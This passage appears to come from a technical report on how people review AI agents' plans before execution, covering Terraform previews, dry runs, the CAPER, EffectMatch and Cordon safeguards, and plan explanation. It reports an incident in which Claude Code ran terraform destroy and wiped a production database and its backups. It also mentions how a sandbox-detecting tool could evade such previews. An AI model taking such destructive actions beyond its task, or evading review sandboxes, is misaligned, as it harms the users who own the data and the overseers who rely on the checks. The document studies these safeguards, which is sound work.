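The expected effects in an annotated plan are the planner's own predictions, so they will probably be wrong if the planner has misunderstood the database. A preview is a prediction that other software computes from the current state of the system. For the account deletion, that software could run the agent's query on the live database and list the rows that would be deleted.

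Many previews are diffs, which list the differences between two versions of something. Programmers use diffs to review changes to code, and some tools for managing servers produce a similar list before they change anything.

### How Terraform computes a plan

Terraform, a tool from the company HashiCorp, sets up servers, networks and databases on cloud services such as Amazon Web Services (AWS). The user writes a configuration that describes what should exist, and Terraform keeps a record, called the state, of the objects it manages. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform produces a plan in three steps:

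1. It reads the real servers and databases and updates its record of them.
2. It compares the configuration with the updated record.
3. It proposes changes that would make the real objects match the configuration.

The output marks each object that Terraform would create, change or destroy, and ends with totals such as "Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy". That line comes from an example in HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, in which the user had edited only a secret key. Terraform couldn't update the key in place, so it would have to destroy the object that used the key and create a new one. A user describing this edit in prose would probably have called it a change, but the totals count it as one object added and one destroyed.

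Some values don't exist when Terraform computes the plan. AWS gives a new server its identifier only when it creates the server, so the preview shows "(known after apply)" instead.

Terraform also can't preview what provisioners will do. These are scripts and other operations that a configuration can run after creating a server. HashiCorp's *Use provisioners to perform post-apply operations* advises exhausting every alternative first. *Provisioners*, from the documentation for OpenTofu, an open-source version of Terraform, explains that a plan can't show their effects because a provisioner can in principle take any action. A plan could create one server and run a script on it that erases a database, and the totals would still read "1 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy".

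### Saved plans and state drift

The system may change between the preview and the execution, which engineers call drift. By default, Terraform computes a new plan just before making changes and asks the user to approve it. The user can also save a plan to a file and apply it later. Terraform then makes only the changes in the file and doesn't ask again, which suits a company whose reviewers have already approved the plan. The file contains any passwords in the configuration as plain text, even if Terraform hides them on the screen, so it may show a reviewer much more than the review requires.

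Terraform rejects some saved plans that are out of date. A user replying to kansberry's *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"* on HashiCorp's forum explained that each new version of Terraform's record has a higher serial number. A saved plan includes the serial number of the version it was based on, and Terraform refuses to apply the plan if the latest version has a different number.

This check covers only Terraform's own record of the servers. If a colleague changes a server through the AWS website, the serial number stays the same. HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* confirms that Terraform then makes the approved changes even though the real infrastructure is different. A saved plan therefore fixes the actions, but their effects may still vary. A deletion command that rechecks each account's login date as it runs is stricter.

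Even a fresh preview may omit some drift. According to IBM, newer versions of Terraform report a change made outside Terraform only if it relates to something the current run would modify. This shortens the preview, but a reviewer may not learn that somebody has altered a neighbouring server.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

In February 2026, Claude Code destroyed the live systems of DataTalks.Club, Alexey Grigorev's online course platform. Grigorev recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that this deleted 2.5 years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, along with the automated database snapshots. AWS helped restore the data in about 24 hours.

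Tom's Hardware reports that Grigorev had been moving a second website onto the same infrastructure, against Claude's advice. According to Fortune (2026), a setup mistake on a new laptop meant that the automation misidentified what was real and erased the live system instead of just removing duplicates. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* adds that an outdated copy of Terraform's state file was back in place when the agent ran `terraform destroy`, which destroys every object Terraform manages in that workspace.

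A preview would very likely have shown the problem. Terraform can list every object it is about to destroy, and this list would have included the live database and its network. Anyone expecting to remove a few duplicates should have noticed them. Terraform normally shows the list and waits for someone to type "yes", although users can tell it to skip the confirmation. But someone other than the agent would have had to read the preview, and Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it make and execute the changes from start to finish.

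The preview probably wouldn't have shown that the backups would disappear too, because they were automated snapshots made by AWS itself, and Terraform lists only the objects it manages. A reviewer might have approved the deletion believing that a snapshot would remain.

A preview can also mislead if the record it is based on is wrong. When Terraform has no record of any existing objects, it proposes to create everything in the configuration and reports nothing to destroy. That may be how the duplicates arose.

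### Dry runs in Kubernetes

In a dry run, software processes a request but doesn't save the result. Kubernetes, a system for running applications across many machines, originally did this on the user's computer. As the Kubernetes project (2019) explained, a local dry run misses much of what the server does. The server fills in default values and rejects some requests that look valid locally, and separate programs called webhooks may alter the request. A server-side dry run includes these steps but saves nothing, and the user can then compare the result with what is running now.

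This works only if the webhooks have no real effects, such as sending an email, during a dry run. Kubernetes' *KEP-576*, the design document for the feature, therefore requires the server to reject a dry run unless the webhooks involved are declared to handle it correctly. Rejecting the dry run is inconvenient, but safer than a preview that skips a webhook or changes something.

Even a server-side dry run doesn't start applications or contact outside systems, according to the documentation for Knative, which runs on top of Kubernetes. So it can show that the server would accept an application's settings, but not that the application would start.

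### Previewing the account deletion

Many databases can preview a deletion by carrying it out and then undoing it. They do this in a transaction, a group of changes that the database either keeps or discards as a whole. Here the comments show the results:

```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM accounts WHERE last_login < :cutoff;   -- 4,120 rows deleted
SELECT count(*) FROM accounts;                     -- 45,880 rows remain
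ROLLBACK;                                          -- all 50,000 are back
```

This can show whether deleting an account also removes the customer's invoices, which the agent's script left unclear. If it does, the invoices will be missing inside the transaction, and a preview that counts invoices will show a lower number. But whether the reviewer learns about the 310 active customers depends on what else the preview displays.

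| Information in the preview | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Number of deletions | 4,120 accounts |
| Date of last login | Every date is more than two years old |
| Date of last request through the programming interface | 310 accounts made a request in the past day |

The login dates would make the mistake harder to notice, because they seem to confirm the plan. The company could instead require every preview of an account deletion to include traffic from all sources. Somebody who knows the service would have to write this rule, but only once, and it would work even if the agent would not have checked the traffic itself.

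The order of the rows matters too. If the preview sorts all 4,120 by account number, the active customers will be scattered through a list that few people will read to the end. Sorting by most recent activity of any kind would put an active customer on the first line.

Rolling back a transaction doesn't undo anything outside the database. If the deletion makes another program email each account's owner immediately, 4,120 customers will get emails saying their accounts are gone, even though the deletion was only a preview. An open transaction can also block other changes to the same tables, so it can't stay open during a review. The company could avoid both problems by running the preview on a copy of the database that has no connection to the email system. But the copy might be out of date or lack the traffic records, and the preview wouldn't show that the deletion sends emails.

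### CAPER

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CAPER, which previews a coding agent's commands by running them. The paper gives the example of `make clean`, which carries out whatever instructions a project has stored under the name "clean". In one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another it deletes the source code, and a check on the command's text can't distinguish the two cases.

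CAPER handles each command in four steps:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there without network access, recording the files it reads and changes and any connections it attempts.
3. It condenses this record into a report, reducing the median size from 62.5 KB to 0.9 KB.
4. A second language model compares the report with the user's request. If it approves, CAPER keeps the result. Otherwise CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

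Wu and colleagues tested CAPER on two sets of tasks, SABER and YoloFS-Ext. SABER contains 682 tasks in which the agent causes harm if it carries out a reasonable-looking request carelessly. YoloFS-Ext has 102 dangerous tasks, in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. Each dangerous task is paired with a harmless one that has the same request and command.

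| Safeguard | Harm in SABER | Harm in YoloFS-Ext | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER in Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| CAPER in the researchers' own harness | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The researchers also replaced the observed effects with a language model's prediction of them. Harm in YoloFS-Ext was then 3.9%, which differed by only four tasks from the result with observed effects, but the reviewing model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Observing the effects therefore helped mainly by reducing the number of harmless commands the reviewer blocked. A weaker reviewing model also blocked fewer twins when it had the observed effects, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%, so providing the observed effects doesn't make up for a reviewer that misjudges them.

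CAPER did worst on the SABER tasks that involved destroying data, where 14.3% ended in harm, about the same as with auto mode (13.0%). This may be because, when a user has asked for a deletion, observing it doesn't show whether the right data was deleted.

The tests covered only shell commands, ran each task once, and included no attacker who adapted to CAPER, for example by using a tool that detects the container and delays its harmful action. The network was also off. A company's account database is usually on another machine, so the deletion command would fail in CAPER's container unless the company copied the database there.

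### EffectMatch

A reviewer can also approve a set of changes in advance and let software check that nothing else happens. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents EffectMatch, a system that does this for databases and some other services. The application, not the agent, specifies the approved changes, *A*. EffectMatch runs the command in a transaction and collects the actual changes, *E*, while the transaction is still open. It keeps the result only if *E* = *A* and EffectMatch has covered or blocked every route by which the command could make lasting changes.

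Suppose the application has approved changing invoice 4711 from "pending" to "paid", but a database trigger, a rule that makes further changes automatically, also adds a notification. The command reports success, but *E* contains the notification and *A* doesn't, so EffectMatch undoes both changes. EffectMatch also rejects the payment if the company blocklists the vendor after the approval, because each approval applies only to one execution and to the state in which it was given.

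Zhang and colleagues used 38 pairs of cases to illustrate the limits of reviewing only the request. The two cases in each pair looked identical before execution, but one had a hidden extra effect. A reviewer who sees only the request has to treat both alike, so a reviewer who approves *x* of the clean cases can stop at most 38 − *x* of the others. GPT-5.6 Sol approved 8 clean cases and stopped 30 of the others. Checking the effects after execution allowed all 38 clean cases and stopped all 38 others.

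The largest test used 206 shopping, customer-support and travel tasks, each run three times. EffectMatch kept the results of all 618 correct runs. When the researchers made the agent's recorded actions skip a change, direct execution saved a wrong result in 354 of 618 runs, while EffectMatch saved none. But the approved outcome in this test was the saved result of an earlier correct run, which doesn't exist for a new task. For 12 of the tasks, the researchers instead worked out the approved outcome from the request, the initial data and the business rules. EffectMatch kept all 36 correct results and rejected all 117 wrong ones. The researchers introduced the faults themselves, and the business tools were local simulations.

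In the account deletion example, *A* is difficult to specify. If the administrator approves the 4,120 rows that the agent selected, *E* will equal *A* and EffectMatch will keep the deletion. EffectMatch would undo the deletion only if somebody had worked out the approved set independently, for instance from the traffic records, and found 3,810 accounts.

Some services can't hold a change for inspection before it takes effect. When an agent pays through another company, for example, EffectMatch can restrict the request beforehand and read the outcome afterwards. If the outcome is wrong, it can stop the agent's later steps but can't recover the money.

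### Cordon

Several harmless-looking steps can add up to a harmful result. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent investigating an outage that reads logs containing a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to the engineers on call. Each step is reasonable, but the message may reveal the key.

The Cordon system treats the whole task as one transaction. It makes file changes in a shadow copy that only the agent can see, and holds messages and other outside effects in an outbox. It also records which results the agent used in each later step. At the end, it checks all of this together, then either keeps the changes and releases the outbox or discards both.

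An outbox would solve the email problem in the account deletion by holding the 4,120 messages until the deletion was final. Cordon can also stop a task that deletes too much. In one test, a cleanup command stayed within the folder it had permission to change but deleted more than the policy allowed, so Cordon discarded the deletions. A similar limit would make somebody look at the account deletion more closely, but it wouldn't identify the mistake, because a correct plan to delete 3,810 accounts would also exceed it.

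Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. An ordinary agent caused harm in all of them. Versions of existing defences prevented the harm in 14 workflows and detected it only afterwards in five more, while Cordon prevented it in all 45. They designed these workflows around five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address. The result therefore shows that the rules work as intended, but it doesn't measure how much harm they would prevent in ordinary use. On harmless tasks from two standard benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

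Cordon was also better at cleaning up after a failed step than Git, the tool programmers commonly use to restore earlier versions of their files. In all 15 trials, Cordon left no stray changes and the task could continue. Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences, because it doesn't remove new files that Git wasn't tracking.

These guarantees cover only actions that pass through Cordon and whose effects it can observe. Once Cordon releases an email, it can record that the email was released but can't take it back. The prototype's shadow copy is designed mainly for files, so a company would need to add support for its live customer database before Cordon could undo the deletion of an account.

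## Choosing how much detail a reviewer should see

A full preview of the account deletion lists 4,120 accounts, and the PDDL plan has 8,240 actions. Few administrators will read either to the end, so somebody has to decide what to leave out. Some omission is sensible anyway. Bratman, Israel and Pollack argued in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* that agents with limited time and knowledge should make partial plans, which settle the ends and leave some of the means for later. For example, someone can decide to buy a book before choosing a route to the shop or a way to pay.

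### Refinements and a test for sufficient detail

An abstract step stands for a set of more detailed ways to carry it out, called its refinements. The refinements of "buy the book" include paying by card and paying in cash. Vega-Brown and Roy (2018) define the steps of a robot's plan this way in *Admissible Abstractions for Near-optimal Task and Motion Planning*. A step might be the set of all paths that stay inside one region and end in the next, and refining it means narrowing that set.

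A plan is detailed enough to answer a reviewer's question if every permitted way of filling in the remaining details gives the same answer.

The refinements of "remove unused accounts" differ in at least three ways. The executor can select accounts by last login (4,120) or by traffic from any source (3,810). It can erase them or deactivate them, and it can back them up first or not. That makes eight refinements. If each backup and each removal takes one database call, they compare like this:

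| Method of removal | Calls (selected by login) | Calls (selected by all traffic) | Active customers who permanently lose data (login) | Active customers who permanently lose data (all traffic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back up, then erase | 8,240 | 7,620 | 0 | 0 |
| Erase only | 4,120 | 3,810 | 310 | 0 |
| Back up, then deactivate | 8,240 | 7,620 | 0 | 0 |
| Deactivate only | 4,120 | 3,810 | 0 | 0 |

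Suppose the administrator wants to know whether the job will stay under a cap of 9,000 calls. It will in all eight cases, so "remove unused accounts" is detailed enough. But if the administrator wants to know whether any active customer could permanently lose data, the answer is different in one of the eight cases, so the plan needs more detail. Adding "back up every account first" would settle this question, even though the plan still wouldn't specify how the executor selects the accounts. It wouldn't settle whether active customers lose access, because that depends on which accounts the executor selects.

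The test makes sense because nobody can work out the answer from the plan if two permitted refinements give different answers. If all permitted refinements agree, further steps can't change the answer.

However, a plan can pass the test and still leave out facts the reviewer needs. A list of 4,120 deletion commands has only one refinement, so it passes for every question, but it doesn't show that 310 of the accounts are active. A reviewer can use the test to decide when to stop asking for more steps, but they may still need more information about the database.

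The test also depends on which refinements the plan's wording and the software's controls permit. If the database blocks the erasure of any account without a backup, the harmful refinement is no longer possible, and the original three words are enough to answer the question about data loss. A reviewer can therefore either ask for more detail or restrict what the executor may do.

### Whether an outline can be carried out

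Planning researchers have used abstract steps mainly to make planning faster. An early example is ABSTRIPS, a successor to STRIPS that Earl Sacerdoti published in 1974. As *The Fast Downward Planning System* (2011) explains, ABSTRIPS ignores some preconditions, finds a plan for the simplified task, and then inserts actions to satisfy the preconditions it ignored. For the deletion, it might ignore `backed-up a1`:

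1. Without that precondition, `delete a1` is a complete plan.
2. The planner restores the precondition, which is false because the account has no backup.
3. The planner inserts `back-up a1` before the deletion.

If the backup storage is full and no action can free space, the last step fails, and the planner has to go back and look for a different outline.

Bacchus and Yang (1991), in *The Downward Refinement Property*, studied the condition that would rule this out. A hierarchy has the downward refinement property if, whenever a detailed solution exists, the planner can turn every abstract solution into a detailed one without going back to a higher level. In a longer paper, *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, they call this a strong requirement that planning problems don't often meet in practice. In their experiments with ABSTRIPS and another planner,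 abstraction made the search more efficient only when most abstract solutions could be refined, and otherwise sometimes made it less efficient.

Bacchus and Yang modelled such cases by giving each abstract solution a fixed probability of being refinable to the next level. If that probability is 90% and an outline must pass through four levels, it has about a 66% chance of being refinable through all four. A reviewer may therefore approve an outline that the planner later has to replace, and the approval shouldn't carry over to the replacement.

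*Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) gives conditions under which conclusions about an outline also hold at the detailed level, including whether the executor can carry out the plan and what it will achieve. But these conditions require a formal specification of both levels and of how each abstract action translates into a detailed program. Someone would have to write these specifications for the database before an administrator could benefit.

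### Angelic semantics

A planner would save a lot of work if it could tell whether an outline will succeed before filling it in. Jason Wolfe's *Hierarchical Methods for Optimal Long-Term Planning* gives the example of earning a PhD, which may take millions of actions at the level of reading a word or striking a key. Wolfe, Bhaskara Marthi and Stuart Russell developed a method for evaluating outlines called angelic semantics, which describes an abstract step by the set of states that at least one of its refinements can reach.

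The name comes from a distinction in computer science between two ways of treating an open choice. Angelic choice avoids failure whenever possible (Ribeiro, 2014, *Angelic Processes*), while treating a choice as demonic means assuming the worst outcome. A planner can treat its own choices as angelic because it will make them itself, in its own interest.

The exact set of reachable states is often too hard to compute, so the planner uses an optimistic and a pessimistic description of it. In the example, "remove unused accounts" leaves 45,880 accounts if the executor selects by login and 46,190 if it selects by all traffic. (Deactivated accounts count as removed.)

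| Description | States it includes | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Every reachable state, and possibly some unreachable ones | 45,500 to 46,500 accounts | If none of these states meets the goal, no refinement works |
| Pessimistic | Only states that are definitely reachable, though possibly not all of them | 45,880 accounts | If one of these states meets the goal, some refinement works |

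If the goal is to have fewer than 45,000 accounts, the planner can reject the step immediately. If the goal is fewer than 46,000, the planner can confirm that the step can achieve it. If the goal is between 46,100 and 46,200, neither description shows whether the step can achieve it, so the planner has to examine the refinements.

Wolfe, Marthi and Russell point out in *Decomposed Hierarchical Planning* that pessimistic descriptions let a planner commit to an abstract plan that is provably correct. But "correct" here means only that some refinement of the plan reaches the goal. If the goal is fewer than 46,000 accounts, the refinement that reaches it removes the 310 active customers.

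### When someone else chooses the refinement

A planner that will choose the refinement itself needs only one that works. A reviewer who leaves the choice to an executor needs every permitted refinement to be acceptable. If R(a) is the set of permitted refinements of step a, the two requirements are:

- Planner: there is an r in R(a) that reaches the goal.
- Reviewer: every r in R(a) is acceptable.

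In an example from Bratman and colleagues, a plan to spend all one's cash at lunch is compatible with a plan to buy a book, because the book can be bought with a card. But suppose an assistant is buying the book and may use the same cash. The plans could conflict, and the employer would have to tell the assistant to use the card.

The same difference affects estimates of how many calls a step will take. Vega-Brown and Roy define an upper bound on the cost of an abstract step, but it applies to the lowest-cost refinement. For the deletion, that refinement takes 3,810 calls, so a planner could correctly give an upper bound of 4,000 and the executor could still make 8,240. To limit the number of calls, a reviewer needs an upper bound that covers every permitted refinement.

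Clement, Durfee and Barrett (2007), in *Abstract Reasoning for Planning and Coordination*, show how software can check both requirements. It starts with the conditions and effects of the lowest-level actions and works upwards, marking each one as something that "must" or "may" apply to the step above. It also combines their use of resources. One of their examples is a rover on Mars that can drive between two points by several routes:

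| Power available | Can the rover make the trip? |
|---|---|
| 3 watts | No, whichever route it takes |
| 4 watts | Only with some choices of route and timing |
| 6 watts | Yes, whichever route it takes |

A planner could work with 4 watts, but someone who delegates the choice of route should insist on 6. In the account deletion, the administrator would know to read further if the top line had a label such as "may erase active customers' data".

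These labels can be more cautious than necessary. To save computation, the software summarises each step from the summaries one level down, so it sometimes marks a condition as "may" when every refinement requires it. This could give a reviewer more to read, but it wouldn't hide a condition that the action descriptions include.

Requiring every refinement of a plan to be acceptable can also make the plan less efficient. In a factory example from Clement and colleagues, three managers share machines and transport. If they work one after another, they avoid all conflicts and each can choose the details freely. To work at the same time, they must examine one another's plans more closely and may have to commit to particular refinements. Similarly, a reviewer can approve a short, restrictive plan or read a longer one that allows the executor to do more.

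### Weighing reading time against hidden errors

A reviewer may reasonably accept a small risk to avoid hours of reading. Suppose that one plan in ten contains a serious error, that a reviewer's time costs $1 a minute, and that reviewers catch every error visible at the level they read. The expected total cost is then:

reading cost + 0.1 × share of errors hidden × cost of an error

With invented figures for three levels of detail, the totals are:

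| What the reviewer reads | Time | Errors hidden | Total if an error costs $100 | Total if it costs $10,000 | Total if it costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 1 minute | 90% | $10.00 | $901 | $9,001 |
| Ten-step outline | 10 minutes | 30% | $13.00 | $310 | $3,010 |
| Script and list of accounts | 5 hours | 5% | $300.50 | $350 | $800 |

The sentence is cheapest if an error costs less than $150, and the outline is cheapest from there up to $11,600. Above that, the company should pay for five hours of reading. A reviewer therefore needs to read less when errors are easier to correct. If deactivating the accounts for a month before erasing them lowered the cost of an error from $10,000 to $100, one sentence would be enough.

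The assumption that reviewers catch every visible error is generous. If fatigue made them miss half the errors visible in the script and list, 52.5% of all errors would get through, and the total for a $100,000 error would rise from $800 to $5,550. The outline would then be the better choice, because the extra detail would make the review slower and less safe.

### Detail on demand

A reviewer can read some parts of a plan in more detail than others. If every step opens into ten smaller ones, a plan with three levels below the top line has 1,111 lines, but a reviewer who follows a single branch to the bottom reads only 31.

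*Towards A Robot Explanation System* (2019) recommends that a robot give a short explanation first and more detail if the user asks, with different versions for bystanders, operators and programmers. *HEXAR* (2026) has separate explainers for different parts of a robot, such as navigation and task planning, and a selector that chooses which one answers a question. These explanations can be only as good as the information the robot supplies. If the deletion agent kept no record of why it used the login column, a reviewer who opened that step might see no reason, or one the model made up afterwards.

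Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, try to match the detail to what the reader already knows. They treat the reader's understanding as a version of the planner's domain model with some facts missing. The software doesn't know which facts these are, so it works as follows:

1. It builds a set of possible reader models, from the full domain model to one with all the facts in question removed.
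2. The reader proposes an alternative plan. The software keeps only the models in which that alternative would work, since the reader evidently believes that it would.
3. It looks for the cheapest set of facts that would show why the alternative fails, even to the least informed reader who might have proposed it. The same facts will also be enough for readers who know more.

In one example, a rover returns to its base before collecting a rock sample, and the operator asks why it doesn't go straight to the rock. The software explains that collecting a sample requires a battery level above 75%. It doesn't mention the rover's storage or its other battery thresholds, because they don't affect the answer.

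Finding the shortest explanation is NP-complete, so Sreedharan and colleagues also tried a faster approximate method. On rover problems with four alternatives to rule out, it took 49 seconds instead of 204, and its explanations were only about 5% longer. With one alternative, an explanation changed an average of 3.6 details in the reader's model, compared with about 169 if every missing fact had been explained.

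In another demonstration of the method, a robot needed a person's help to put a jar of sugar on a high shelf. If a novice asks why, they learn that the robot can't reach the shelf, while an expert who suggests gripping the jar lower down learns that this would cause a collision with the table.

Sreedharan and colleagues didn't test whether people understood the explanations. They also assumed that a reader's knowledge is incomplete but not wrong, which rules out an administrator who wrongly believes that every customer logs in.

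### Opening the right step without suspecting a problem

Detail on demand has a serious weakness because readers must already suspect a problem to open the right step. The administrator asked the system to remove unused accounts, and the plan appears to do that. They have no alternative to propose, and no more reason to open the selection step than the backup step.

One reply is that the software could volunteer explanations. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) describes a robot that predicts which of its actions will surprise a particular user and explains those. For example, a robot taking a used cup to the dishwasher might explain that the door is closed and that it intends to open it. This would help when a sensible action looks strange. It would not help with the faulty deletion, which does not surprise the administrator because the agent makes the same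 assumption.

Software can also choose which steps to open by looking for possible conflicts. Clement and colleagues use a rule called "expand most threats first" to choose which parts of a plan to examine in detail. For the deletion, the company could supply standing questions, such as whether any account with recent traffic will lose access, and the software could open every step where the answer depends on which refinement is chosen. The administrator wouldn't need to suspect a problem, but someone would have to think of the question beforehand and include traffic in the domain model.

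Reviewers can find some unforeseen errors by opening steps at random. If one of ten steps is flawed, opening two gives a 20% chance of seeing the flaw. That is poor protection for a single deletion, but if an agent made the same mistake in 20 plans, a reviewer who opened two steps in each would have about a 99% chance of opening the faulty step at least once. The reviewer would still have to recognise the mistake. An administrator who opens the selection step and finds `last_login` may think it is reasonable.

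## Explaining a plan: reconciling models and answering "why not something else?"

A reviewer can understand every step of a plan and still find it odd. This often happens because the planner's domain model differs from the reviewer's on the current state or on what an action requires, does or costs. Showing the steps in more detail won't help, because the reviewer already knows what the executor will do and wants to know why the plan makes sense.

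Suppose a robot is searching a damaged building while its supervisor waits outside with a map from before the accident. Two corridors lead to the next room. Corridor A would take 5 units of effort if it were clear, and corridor B takes 9. The robot plans to take B because rubble blocks A. The supervisor's map shows A as open, so the plan looks wasteful.

### Model reconciliation

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues treat an explanation as a set of corrections to the reviewer's model. Earlier planners mostly justified their decisions in terms of their own models, which the paper calls a "soliloquy". For example, a robot can correctly report that B is the best route, but the supervisor's floor plan will still show a better one.

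Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and C\*(M) the lowest cost of any plan that reaches the goal in M. If π doesn't work in M, its cost is infinite. The software starts with the planner's model P, the reviewer's model R, and a plan π that is optimal in P. It then looks for a set of corrections E, all of them true in P, such that:

C(π, R + E) = C\*(R + E)

In words, no plan has a lower cost than π in the reviewer's corrected model. A correction can change the initial state, the goal, or an action's preconditions, effects or cost. In the example, the single correction "A is blocked" is enough, because it makes B the lowest-cost route in the supervisor's model too.

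Most of the differences between the two models may have nothing to do with the plan, so Chakraborti and colleagues define two kinds of explanation that are shorter than a full list. A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that makes the plan optimal for the reviewer. A minimally monotonic explanation is the smallest set that also keeps the plan optimal whatever other differences the reviewer discovers later.

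Adding a corridor C with a cost of 7 shows why these can differ. The supervisor believes that the corridor's door is locked and its floor is dry, but the door is unlocked and the corridor is flooded. The models now differ on three facts.

| What the robot tells the supervisor | Cheapest route in the supervisor's model | Does B now make sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A, at 5 | No |
| A is blocked | B, at 9 | Yes |
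| A is blocked, C is unlocked | C, at 7 | No |
| A is blocked, C is flooded | B, at 9 | Yes |
| All three facts | B, at 9 | Yes |

"A is blocked" is the minimally complete explanation, but it works only while the supervisor wrongly believes that C is locked. If a colleague mentions that C is unlocked, the supervisor will wonder why the robot isn't using it. Telling the supervisor about both the rubble in A and the flood in C prevents this, so those two facts are the minimally monotonic explanation.

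The software finds a minimally complete explanation by starting from the reviewer's model and trying single corrections, then pairs, then larger sets, until the plan is optimal. It finds a minimally monotonic one by starting from the planner's model and looking for the largest set of differences it can safely leave out, which here contains only the unlocked door. Once it finds that leaving out the flood makes C look better, it can skip every larger set that includes the flood.

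These searches can be slow. Ten differences allow 1,024 possible models, and the software may have to solve a planning problem for each one it tests. On one block-stacking problem, finding a minimally complete explanation took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. The explanations were short. In four block-stacking problems with ten differences each, the minimally complete explanations had two or three corrections and the minimally monotonic ones had three to five.

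### Contrastive explanation

Reviewers often have a particular alternative in mind. *Explainable Planning* (Fox, Long and Magazzeni, 2017) points out that someone who asks "Why did you do A?" may mean "I would have done B." A contrastive explanation shows what would happen if the planner did B, whereas answering that A brought the planner closer to its goal only states the obvious.

In one of their examples, a plan for two rovers has Rover 0 collect a rock sample, and a user asks why Rover 1 doesn't do it. The software can answer in three steps:

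1. It turns the question into a constraint by removing Rover 0's sampling action from the domain model.
2. It runs the planner again. In the new plan, Rover 1 collects the sample along with everything else.
3. It compares the plans. The original takes about 53 units of time and the alternative about 63.

The user might then ask why Rover 1 does everything in the new plan. When Fox and colleagues required Rover 0 to do something, the planner added a pointless drive. When they required Rover 0 to achieve one of the mission's goals without taking the rock sample, it found no plan. Comparing the plans showed that these alternatives were worse, but not why. The reason was in the problem description, where Rover 0 can't reach the soil the mission needs and only Rover 1 has a suitable camera for the photograph.

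In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), Krarup, Krivic and colleagues automated the method for seven kinds of question. To make the planner use a particular action, for example, their software creates a fact that only this action can make true and adds it to the goal. The user can keep adding constraints, and a validator checks each new plan against the original model.

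A constraint can only rule out plans, so if the original plan was optimal, no alternative can beat it on the same measure. If an alternative does beat it, the planner had missed a better plan.

Suppose the company's backup tool can copy all 4,120 selected accounts in one call, but the agent plans to back them up one at a time. A reviewer asks why it doesn't back them up together. The software plans again with the constraint that the accounts be backed up together, and the number of database calls falls from 8,240 to 4,121. The agent had no good reason for its original choice, so the reviewer should ask for the new plan.

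Planners often settle for a plan that works on difficult problems, so it isn't rare for a user's question to lead to a better one. Krarup and colleagues tested their method with randomly generated questions and found that many of the resulting constraints on harder problems led to better plans. The largest improvement shortened a plan for moving and stacking crates from about 256 units of time to 171. The planner also found no plan within the time limit for 86 of the 840 constrained problems, so a user who gets no alternative can't conclude that none exists.

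The result of a comparison also depends on what the software measures. Suppose the administrator asks why the agent doesn't spare accounts with recent traffic. A plan that spares them deletes 3,810 accounts instead of 4,120. This plan looks worse if the software counts deleted accounts and better if the software counts customers who keep their service. The explanation should therefore state the measure, and the reviewer should be able to change it.

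### Studies with people

People seem to ask contrastive questions about plans. Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions. Of these, 157 began with "why", and in about 90% of the 168, people wanted a decision in the plan contrasted with some alternative. In the most common kind, with 75 questions, people asked why the plan included an action at all.

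They then asked 20 volunteers to use their software to understand a plan for two warehouse robots. Ten saw the original and alternative plans with the differences and costs highlighted. The other ten saw the two plans side by side without highlighting.

| Measure | With highlighting | Without highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Median satisfaction with the explanations (out of 5) | 4 | 3 |
| Average number of questions asked | 5.1 | 3.7 |
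| Average time spent | 24.2 minutes | 21.1 minutes |

The difference in satisfaction was statistically significant, but the test appears to have treated each person's several ratings as independent, which would overstate the certainty. The study also didn't measure whether participants understood the plan correctly. Some participants wanted reasons as well as a comparison, including one who expected "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else".

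Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested model reconciliation in a follow-up paper, using a simulated search of a damaged building. In one experiment, 22 people played the robot and explained 12 routes by marking corrections on a teammate's outdated map. Participants with no limit on what they could mark mostly marked every difference between the maps. Those asked to give as little information as possible mostly produced minimally complete explanations. Many in the unlimited group also added written comments, and they were less sure that map corrections were enough than that they were needed.

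In another experiment, 27 people played the supervisor and judged whether the robot's routes were optimal. They gained 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. After requesting an explanation, they judged correctly in the large majority of cases. Most participants agreed that the explanations were helpful and easy to understand.

Every route in the experiment was possible and every explanation was true, so these results show that people can use true corrections to judge a sound plan, but not that explanations help people catch a bad one. Most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had grown, which would be a drawback if its map were wrong.

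The experiment also included routes that the robot chose because they would look sensible on the supervisor's map. These routes needed no explanation, but their average cost was 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's best routes, which needed about 2.5 corrections. Participants still asked for an explanation of the sensible-looking routes about a third of the time, perhaps because finding the best route takes effort even on a familiar map.

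### What the methods assume

Both methods need an explicit domain model for the planner, which a language-model agent usually doesn't have. It can write a plan to delete accounts without having a list of preconditions and effects that software could compare with the administrator's beliefs. Somebody could write such a model afterwards, but explanations based on it may not match how the agent chose its actions.

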